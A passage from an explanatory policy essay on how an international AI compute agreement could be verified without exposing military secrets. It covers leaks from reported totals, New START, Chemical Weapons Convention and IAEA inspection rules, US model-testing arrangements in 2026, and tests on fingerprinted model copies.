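Reporting once a year also conceals when the work took place. Larkfield's chips together could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days, and a yearly total would look the same whether the secret work came in one burst or at a steady pace. Quarterly reports force a company to work slowly or show a jump in a quarterly total, which gives the regulator time to ask questions. They do not reduce how much a patient company could hide, because they add up to the same yearly figure.

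Most of the error is likely to come from the 35%. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but they largely have to rely on the company's claim about how busy the chips were. If the chips really averaged 42%, the true total would be 20% higher than declared. Electricity use gives an outside check, much as economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think an energy reading could give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP, but perhaps only one good enough to catch large violations. Even under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues set, an energy reading could miss hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity. For Larkfield that would be about 0.46 × 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter, almost exactly the gap between its national security entry and the threshold.

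The number format also affects the total. AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If Larkfield calculated its total for 16-bit numbers and the ministry trained with 8-bit ones, an entry of 0.54 could stand for a run of 1.08. The agreement should specify the number format or have companies report chip-hours as well.

Engineers can estimate these errors, but governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismic data.

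### What a series of totals gives away

If Larkfield left out the national security figure at a ministry's request and published the rest, anyone could work out the missing figure by subtracting 1.50 and 0.66 from 2.70. Statistical offices have the same problem when they blank out one cell of a table to protect a single firm, so they usually blank out a second cell as well.

Someone can also subtract figures taken from reports written for different readers. Larkfield might tell the regulator the total computing at all its sites and tell its shareholders how much its commercial sites provide. Each figure could be harmless alone, but the difference between them is the computing at its non-commercial sites. A ministry that reviews each report separately would miss this, so one office would have to keep track of everything the company discloses.

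Changes over time reveal more than any single figure. Suppose Larkfield's national security entries for four quarters are 0.54, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.95. If its total stays the same, 0.54 is about 20,000 chips and 0.95 is about 35,000, so a foreign analyst could conclude that the ministry took over some 15,000 more chips within three months. The reports would not show whether the ministry was training a new model or preparing for a war, but the date, together with troop movements or a new contract, might narrow the possibilities.

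### Making the totals less revealing

Larkfield could round only the total, to the nearest 0.5 × 10²⁶. The total of 2.70 would then become 2.5, which could mean anything from 2.25 to 2.75. Subtracting the exact civilian entries leaves between 0.09 and 0.59 for national security work. The regulator still knows that the secret work was below the threshold, and a foreign analyst knows much less than before. But if the civilian entries then fall by 0.41 while the number of chips stays the same, the analyst can easily guess that the chips moved to secret work. Larkfield would have to round the civilian entries too. With every entry rounded to the nearest 0.5, the secret work could be as large as 1.25, and the regulator could no longer tell whether it was below the threshold without more exact figures of its own.

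Reporting only the national security entry as a range works in a similar way. The regulator has to assume the top of the range, so "between 0.25 and 0.75" counts as 0.75. With a 10% error in the total, that comes to 1.02, just over the threshold. The range would also hide a rise from 0.54 to 0.74 but show one from 0.74 to 0.76.

If Larkfield delayed each report by a year, most of what the reports revealed about a military build-up would be out of date. But the regulator would also lose its warning, since a 33-day run would be long finished and the company could have copied the model many times. Daley writes that a system which finds a banned run only at that stage "provides information, not a warning". A delay therefore suits a rule meant to keep an honest record better than one meant to stop a dangerous run.

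The least revealing report is a yes-or-no answer, such as whether national security work stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP this quarter. But the regulator can't total the compute across quarters from such answers, and two answers of "yes" would allow almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over six months. The agreement could instead require a report on whether any single classified run has passed the threshold, however long it took, but then the regulator would depend on the ministry to say where one run ends and the next begins.

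The question also has to stay the same. If the regulator could choose a new limit each time, it could ask whether the figure was below 0.5 × 10²⁶, then below 0.75 × 10²⁶, and so on. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so seven answers would narrow a figure known to lie between 0 and 10²⁶ to a range smaller than 10²⁴. A ministry that agrees to answer yes-or-no questions should therefore settle their wording and number beforehand.

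Larkfield could also reserve a fixed block of 20,000 chips for the ministry and report 0.54 every quarter, whether or not the ministry used the chips. Like fixed time slots on shared chips, this would hide changes in use, at least until the ministry needed a bigger block. The regulator would have to treat the whole block as busy, so it would learn only an upper limit on the amount of secret work.

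### Attempts to measure the leak

Measuring how much information each remedy still reveals makes it easier to choose between them. Daley wants engineers to test this before an agreement starts, using repeated questions and outside data that a rival could combine with the answers. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not name the study or give its results, including the size of the reduction. He warns that success in these tasks does not establish that a whole agreement could protect secrets from a hostile state.

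*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to audit a computer program whose owner will not show the code. An AI model examines the code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran while keeping the data hidden. The person requesting the audit sets the questions and sees only the answers. A fixed budget limits the questioning, and the paper derives a limit of about 80 bits on what a malicious questioner could extract in one session. A single yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit.

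Eighty bits is about ten characters of ordinary text, which is very little beside a program of millions of characters. But an 80-bit limit would not protect a total. Larkfield's national security entry, stated to the nearest 10²⁴ FLOP, has about 270 possible values, or about eight bits. The limit also applies to only one session, so a regulator that came back every quarter would get another eighty bits each time. For compute reports, the number of bits is therefore a poor guide to harm, because one bit that shows whether military use doubled last month could matter more than a page of code.

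### New START's data exchanges

The New START treaty, in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011, is a well-known example of rivals regularly reporting totals about secret forces. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Twice a year each side gave the other an updated database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, including their locations. They also notified each other of changes between updates, more than 25,000 times in all, while the public saw mainly the totals.

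Inspectors could test the figures by sampling. At a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

The totals had to be exact. In the last set that covered both countries, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the United States 1,420. Rounding to the nearest hundred would have made the Russian figure useless for checking compliance. The two sides could verify the totals because they had agreed to count each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

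Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and ended the exchange of data. The United States withheld its own data in response. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could still use the treaty to check that the other did. The treaty allowed only one extension, which was used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

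An AI agreement built on totals would be just as easy for either side to abandon, and would leave weaker evidence if that happened. An inspector can still look at a missile in its silo after the report, but nobody can go back and measure how busy a chip was last quarter. If Larkfield stopped reporting for a year, the regulator could later recount the chips, but it would need saved records to learn what they had done in the meantime. The agreement should therefore require companies to keep making and storing the records even while one side has suspended the exchange.

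### What the EU and California require

The EU's rule applies to single models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Larkfield's declared run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pass that threshold after about six days if it ran evenly for the whole quarter, so the Commission would be notified long before the run ended. The Commission receives the compute figure and publishes a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets, so the public learns roughly whether a model passed the threshold.

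The Commission's guidelines let companies choose how to estimate computation, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, within 30% of the true figure. This margin matters little when a run uses fifteen times the threshold. On Larkfield's total for the quarter, it would be 0.81 × 10²⁶, more than the whole national security entry. But the Act doesn't require companies to report the total, so the Commission can't subtract the declared runs from it. This protects military secrets well, but it also means the Commission can't tell from the notifications whether a company has trained another model without declaring it.

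The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards it. It does not require companies to publish how much computation they use. When a company releases a model above the threshold, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These larger companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from California's public records law.

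California's rule lets a company redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the cut, and keep the full text for five years. The government explained little about the passages it blacked out of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Under the Californian rule, a company in a similar position might have to say that it had removed two paragraphs on monitoring because they would show how a classified network works. Outsiders could then at least ask whether that reason fits the subject.

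The company decides what to cut, and no official has to approve the cuts first. The clause on cuts also gives no one the right to read the full text, although the Attorney General, who enforces the law, could presumably seek it in court. American officials often classify documents for ten years or more, so a company could lawfully destroy the full text after five years while the reason for hiding it still applied.

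The law also reduces how much a company would need to cut, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A company that supplies the Pentagon can therefore leave such risks out of its assessments. Because this would not count as a cut, the company would not have to describe or justify the omission.

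## Giving inspectors different levels of access

Under California's law, a company that publishes a redacted report keeps the full text, and nobody else has a clear right to read it. An agreement could instead set up tiered access, which lets different inspectors see different amounts of the unpublished text. A defence ministry would disclose less than it would through full publication, and outsiders would have more than the ministry's word to rely on. The main difficulty is that the inspectors with the most access are usually the ones a rival state trusts least.

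### A possible scheme

Suppose an international agreement covers large training runs, including the one that produced Larkfield's model Tern. Four groups could check compliance:

| Group | What it sees | What it may report | Who would believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The model on sale, the declared size of runs, fingerprints of the weights, redacted reports | Anything | Nearly everyone, because others can repeat the check, but it can check little |
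| An international secretariat | Chip inventories, computing totals as ranges, the register of copies, results of reruns | To member states: consistent, inconsistent or not verified | Most states, and a rival if its own nationals help to run the secretariat |
| A panel of about seven people, cleared or jointly chosen | On site: detailed civilian logs, the outside of the classified cluster, disputed contract passages | An answer to an agreed question and how certain it is | Depends on who chose the members |
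| The host state's own cleared evaluators | The classified copy, the ministry's training logs, results of secret tests | A signed answer to an agreed question; details only to their own government | The host's public and allies, up to a point |

Each group passes on an answer but not the evidence behind it. Suppose the question is whether the ministry's further training of Tern stayed below the reporting amount of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The host's evaluators read the ministry's logs and sign a "yes". The panel never reads the logs, but it chooses which days the evaluators must examine and confirms that the files match fingerprints the ministry published at the time. The secretariat records the question as settled, and the public learns that no question about Larkfield is open. Only the host's evaluators have seen the evidence, so if their "yes" was false, the endorsements of the panel and the secretariat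 add little assurance.

Parts of the scheme would be much easier to set up than others. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use with possible AI equivalents. She rated a public database of news, patents, chip shipments and model releases as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anybody's consent. She gave a low rating to a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which the secretariat would need, because no body has the power to demand it. Krawec also thinks the IAEA works largely because its analysts compare what states report, what inspectors collect and what other sources contain. The AI secretariat could do the same with the answers from the four groups. For example, if the host's evaluators reported almost no training while chip deliveries to the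 ministry doubled, the secretariat would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

### Why a rival distrusts inspectors whom the host has cleared

A security clearance means the host trusts a person to keep its secrets, so a rival has to wonder whether that person would also keep quiet about a violation.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the ministry has broken the limit. The rival expects the host's evaluators to report a clean result whenever the ministry complies, and to cover up a violation nine times out of ten. The probability that the ministry complied and the report is clean is 0.8, and the probability that it cheated and the report is clean is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After reading a clean report, the rival should put the chance of a violation at 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, which is almost the same as before. If the rival thought that the inspectors would miss or hide only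 one violation in ten, the same clean report would bring the chance down to about 2%.

Negotiators and researchers have several answers to this, and most of them come from older treaties.

**The two sides could choose the inspectors jointly.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member state demands an inspection of another, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) picks the team, which cannot include nationals of either state. The OPCW sends governments the inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications in advance, and each government has 30 days to respond, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. A government cannot reject an inspector once the OPCW has announced an inspection. For AI, each side might propose twenty people, reject up to five of the other's, and draw seven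 by lot from the rest.

The limit on strikes would also have to cover clearances refused by the host's security service, because otherwise the host could reject any number of inspectors. It may also be hard to find twenty suitable people. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of a senior engineer on the most advanced AI models at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the qualified candidates will have worked for the companies they would inspect, or hope to.

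**The rival chooses what to check.** The ministry first publishes fingerprints of every day's records. The rival then picks the days to check, and the host's evaluators open the records for those days. If traces of a violation appear on a tenth of the days, 20 days picked at random have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluators could still lie about what they found, so a member of the joint panel should watch them open the file, even if from too far away to read it.

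**The rival state could send its own inspectors.** For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that states in bilateral treaties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. A rival readily believes its own staff, but the host has to worry about spying. This approach therefore probably works only outside the classified building, where inspectors could count chips as they arrive.

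One option is to use an international staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found institutional inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and in 4.9% of those in bilateral ones. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The secretariat still needs oversight, though, and powerful states want a part in it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI body would probably have to reserve seats for the United States and China, the two states it would most need to inspect.

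None of these answers would persuade a rival that expects the ministry to forge its records from the first day. That rival would have to rely on evidence it can gather without the host's help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a multilateral AI treaty forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and other national monitoring. This would be new, since all ten such provisions in their data are in bilateral treaties.

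### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under managed access, the host of an on-site inspection may hide unrelated secrets but must still help settle whether it is complying. The most detailed rules cover challenge inspections, in which one member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention accuses another and demands that the OPCW inspect a particular place. The accused state cannot refuse. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, explains in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* that members should first try to resolve doubts by consulting and exchanging information whenever possible.

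*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable. Most deadlines are counted from the team's arrival at an agreed point of entry, such as an airport.

1. **The request.** The accusing state names the site, the rule it thinks the other has broken and its evidence. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
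2. **Notice.** The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives.
3. **Exits, from hour 12.** The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over when they get there.
4. **The perimeter, by hour 36.** The host brings the team to the edge of the site. It may have proposed a wider boundary than the accuser drew, but not a smaller one. The inspectors may begin taking air and soil samples outside it.
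5. **Access, by hour 108.** The two sides can argue over the boundary for up to 72 hours more. After that the host's version stands, and the inspectors must be let in.
6. **The inspection.** The team has up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

Inside, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that a sample from a factory doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room.

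The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms within a sensitive building. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and three contain evidence of a violation. Inspectors who choose 10 rooms at random have about a 59% chance of entering at least one of the three, and choosing 20 raises this to 88%. The host keeps most of its secrets but cannot know in advance which rooms the inspectors will choose.

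If the host gives less than full access, it must "make every reasonable effort" to offer another way of settling the concern, such as lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may not use the secrecy rules to conceal a violation. The final report must include an assessment of how much access the team got and whether it was enough.

### The same inspection in a data centre

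The chemical weapons inspection rules protect secrets partly by letting the host log off its computers, but in a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers. Rules for AI would have to let the host hide what is on its screens but require it to preserve records of what the chips did.

The timetable is also too slow. Traces of a chemical agent can survive for days, but a company can delete the logs of a training run in minutes, long before hour 108. Larkfield would therefore have to publish a fingerprint of all its logs within, say, an hour of receiving notice, or better, every day. The inspectors could then spend several days negotiating over what they may read without giving Larkfield the chance to alter the logs undetected.

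The rules on exits need the largest change. The OPCW's inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. An employee could carry out a finished model on a disk in a pocket, or send it over a network. Securing a data centre would mean monitoring its network connections from the moment the site is notified of an inspection. Chips are heavy and numerous enough that inspectors could detect their removal under the OPCW's rules.

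### A power that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, but by 2021 no member state had requested a challenge inspection, and there has been no public sign of a request since. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither country demanded an inspection.

A government that requests an inspection of a suspected violator has to disclose some of its evidence, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.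 This would remove much of the political risk, but someone has to decide how unusual the activity must be, and a low threshold would send inspectors to many data centres where no violation had occurred. For example, the program that recognises training from a building's power use would cause a needless inspection every day unless it combined its results over 24 hours.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol avoids accusations in another way, by letting inspectors visit places beyond those where a state has declared nuclear material. The agency usually gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough when its inspectors are already at the site. It adopted the model text in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from ordinary inspections, and more than 140 states have brought a version into force.

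A state may ask for managed access under the protocol to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places this will affect. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The agency makes such visits every year as routine work, so a visit does not imply that anyone suspects the host.

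| | Challenge inspection | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Another member state | The IAEA |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours until access | Usually 24 hours, sometimes two |
| What the host may protect | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons | Bomb-making knowledge, safety and security, commercial secrets |
| Use | None known | Routine |

The American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance, and the places and information connected with them. This was a fairly small concession in the nuclear case, because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the same clause could exempt any data centre with a classified customer from inspection. It would be better to let the host protect its secrets during an inspection than to exempt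 the site.

### What governments and companies were doing by late 2026

No international secretariat or jointly chosen panel inspects AI development. Most existing arrangements resemble the last row of the first table, where the host state's own evaluators do the inspecting.

In the United States this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office since renamed CAISSI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted that these built on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow tests in classified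 environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

These evaluators could, in principle, see both the civilian and the classified side. But they test what models can do and have no mandate to check how a company trained them. Their independence is also in doubt. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* quotes two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report to it informally. The office had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people AP interviewed feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the office more money and attention. Neither outcome would make its findings more credible to the Chinese government.

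President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), orders a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which buys these companies' models, so a rival government would see the companies' military customer acting as their inspector.

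*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. They told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that other firms would stay out because they knew too little about it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that no one has to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

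Some of this secrecy may be justified. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a much stronger reason to hide test results than to hide the rules. A company could learn which models the rules cover and what it must hand over without anyone learning how well Astra attacks a network.

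Outside evaluators working within the companies would add a group that does not answer to the government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. AP points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dismiss them. An embedded evaluator also sees no more than the company does. An evaluator at Anthropic could see the weights the company handed over for Claude Gov, but not what the military did with them.

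The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, and by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor it. An auditor could help answer the inspector's question about computing totals, since adding up chip-hours is close to ordinary accounting. The auditor would need access to all of a company's sites and a duty to report problems to somebody outside the company.

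Other governments' institutes could partly solve the problem of relying on the host's own inspectors. Microsoft made a similar testing agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A British finding about an American model is somewhat more independent than an American one, but China would still discount it because Britain is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington.

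Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets regulators read secret technical documents when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The documents stay on the authority's premises, and the regulator can see them immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read them. The authority therefore can't refuse access on the grounds of secrecy. Regulators have had little chance to use the rule, as the main duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027. It also excludes military systems and relies on the state's own clearances, so it could reassure citizens but would do little to reassure a rival state.

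### Who decides whether a secret is real

When a ministry refuses an inspector's request, someone has to judge whether the refusal is justified or find a way to make that judgement unnecessary. If the ministry decides alone, any reason it gives will be accepted. A joint commission is only slightly better if it needs consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues describe how the American and Russian commissions under the START treaties met in private and decided everything by consensus, so either government could block a ruling against itself.

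A domestic regulator could turn to a judge. In American freedom-of-information cases, a judge may read the withheld document in private, though judges usually defer to the government on national security. States are unlikely to give a foreign judge this power.

The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly avoids the question. Inspectors don't have to prove that a covered machine is not a real secret, because the host owes them another way of settling the concern whether it is or not. This suits AI well. Suppose the ministry will not let the panel near the 5,000 chips that do its classified work at Larkfield's site. It could offer one of these instead:

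- a count of the chips from delivery records and a view of the room from the door
- a limit on the speed of the connections between the chips, which the panel could check from the network equipment
- a power sensor behind an information barrier that gives one answer per quarter on whether the chips were training a model
- an examination of the logs by the host's evaluators, on days that the panel picks

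Parties can also disagree about what should substitute for direct access. In 2015 the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored the process, and critics objected to Iran collecting evidence about its own conduct. The compromise produced some evidence, and the agency later reported that its findings did not support Iran's account of the building. But it also said that Iran's alterations to the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification.

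If no substitute arrives, the inspector needs a consequence that doesn't depend on proving a violation. An agreement could give the ministry 30 days, after which the inspector would record "not verified". It could also count the closed chips as if they had been training a model the whole time, which for Tern's 84 days would add 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Larkfield's total. The ministry could still keep its secret, but doing so would use up part of its allowance, so this works only if the total counts against a limit. Where companies only have to declare their runs, Daley suggests graduated responses such as tighter inspection or suspending access to each other's markets.

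A clear finding by inspectors may not stop a violation, because the response depends on what governments are willing to do. In 1993 North Korea refused a special IAEA inspection of two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste, calling them military. The agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council within two months, as its rules provide. The crisis led to a deal with the United States in 1994, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

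### Iraq's "sensitive sites"

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere. When Iraq began to keep them out of buildings belonging to its security forces, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, agreed to special procedures in June 1996. Iraq could declare a site sensitive, but it then had to freeze all movement there until a senior Iraqi official arrived, and only four inspectors would go in.

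The rules for inspecting sensitive sites in Iraq were a reasonable form of managed access on paper, but Iraq decided which sites were sensitive, and nobody could overrule it. Labeling a site sensitive delayed the inspection and reduced the size of the team, but Iraq did not have to provide additional evidence in return. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site filmed guards moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

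Iraq then closed its "presidential" sites to inspectors completely. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight of them on condition that diplomats accompany the inspectors. The inspectors found no weapons that spring, which proved very little because Iraq had had months to empty the buildings. Iraq ended its cooperation in the autumn, the inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft began bombing the same week.

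An American-led survey after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had probably refused inspectors access mainly to protect Saddam Hussein, who rightly feared that there were spies among them, and to keep neighbouring countries believing that he still had weapons. The procedures gave even an honest Iraqi official no way to show that a closed building was harmless, and inspectors could not tell whether it was closed to protect Saddam or to hide a laboratory.

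Iraq is an extreme case. It had lost a war, inspectors were there against its will, and its government doubted that sanctions would end even if it complied. A state that joins an AI agreement freely has more reason to make its refusals believable. But an AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake made in Iraq by letting a ministry label any room of a data centre sensitive without having to offer anything in exchange.

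### How much doubt to accept

No set of inspectors will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. The classic example is the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, in which the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both governments knew that seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States had proposed up to twenty inspections two years earlier, so the number it considered sufficient had dropped considerably.

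To see how much the difference mattered, suppose instruments leave 20 tremors unexplained each year, and four of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit the sites of three at random have a 51% chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits raise that to 85%. If only one of the tremors is a test, the chances are 15% and 35%. A government that feared a long series of tests might have accepted either number of visits, while one that thought a single test could be decisive would have found both far too few. These percentages can't be used to determine which fear is right.

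The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where verification would have needed inspectors. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the dispute, describes how opponents of a full ban used the real technical problem that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick was and what would happen to a country caught at it.

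In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard is more useful than a demand for certainty, but people can still disagree about what counts as "significant" and "early enough". The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide, for example, how large a hidden training run must be before it matters, and whether inspectors have to find it before the training ends.

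In the checks on Tern, the regulator would have to rerun about 50 times as many segments to detect a record that was 0.1% false as to detect one that was 5% false, with the same confidence. An opponent of the agreement can always demand that the checks detect a smaller fraction. Daley expects some demands of this kind to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

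Daley proposes that specialists test the ways of cheating before governments commit to positions. The specialists would agree beforehand on what kind of cheater to assume, disclose their funding and have others repeat the work. Where the methods are too sensitive to publish, a cleared or jointly trusted panel would keep them secret and release the conclusions with their margins of error. He concedes that this fails if the parties distrust the panel. Seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests through an international group that spent two decades developing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1996. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could start before any treaty as national or unofficial exercises.

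## Testing a separate copy of the model

An inspector who cannot enter a classified network can still test the model that the ministry started from. The company keeps an evaluation copy outside classified networks for the inspector to test. The results describe the model as it was when the ministry's copy was split off. They also give a rough idea of what the ministry received, so a ministry may object to the test even though nobody touches its own copy.

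### The procedure

For Larkfield's model Tern, the test would take five steps:

1. On 1 June 2027, the split point, Larkfield copies Tern's weights onto a disk while the regulator watches. The file takes up 600 gigabytes, so one disk is enough.
2. The regulator computes the copy's fingerprint and compares it with Larkfield's published commitment. That commitment dates from 24 May, so Larkfield has to publish another one if it trained Tern any further in the last week of May.
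3. Both sides take the disk to neutral premises, a guarded building that neither Larkfield nor the ministry controls. The machines there have no outside connection. Each side could supply several identical machines and let the other choose which to use and which to take apart.
4. The testers, whom the two sides pick as they pick other inspectors, run the tests and release only the agreed results. The sides settle the pass marks and the wording of the answer beforehand.
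5. The testers destroy the copy or seal it.

Destroying the copy prevents later theft, but a disputed test can then be repeated only if Larkfield still has its own file. The agreement could require Larkfield to keep that file, since a substitute would not match the fingerprint. Sealing the copy instead is worth the extra risk of theft mainly if Larkfield might claim to have lost its file. In that case, the two sides could encrypt the disk and each hold half of the key.

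A rehearsal would help, and Larkfield could begin with an old model that it no longer sells. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

### Matching the file and the software around it

The fingerprint is the easiest way to prove the model's identity, since an ordinary computer can process 600 gigabytes in well under an hour, but it covers only the weights. Larkfield could present the right file and still run it with a hidden instruction to answer badly or a filter that blocks certain questions. The commitment should therefore also cover the program that runs the model, its standing instructions and its filters.

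Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A fingerprint would show that the file had changed, but not by how much. They suggest an audit trail, a secure record of every version, which could show whether the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. Engineers have tried this for AI models but have not yet made it secure enough to withstand a determined state.

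### Attestation by trusted execution environments

An inspector can also check a model remotely, using a process called remote attestation, if the machine has a trusted execution environment. When the protected part of the processor starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a private key that nobody should be able to extract. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

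*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a protected computing environment for safety tests. The company encrypts its weights, and the tester encrypts the questions and the test program, so that only the protected environment can read them and neither side sees the other's material. The program runs the test and releases one overall score. The processor then signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions, and a public log records the statement.

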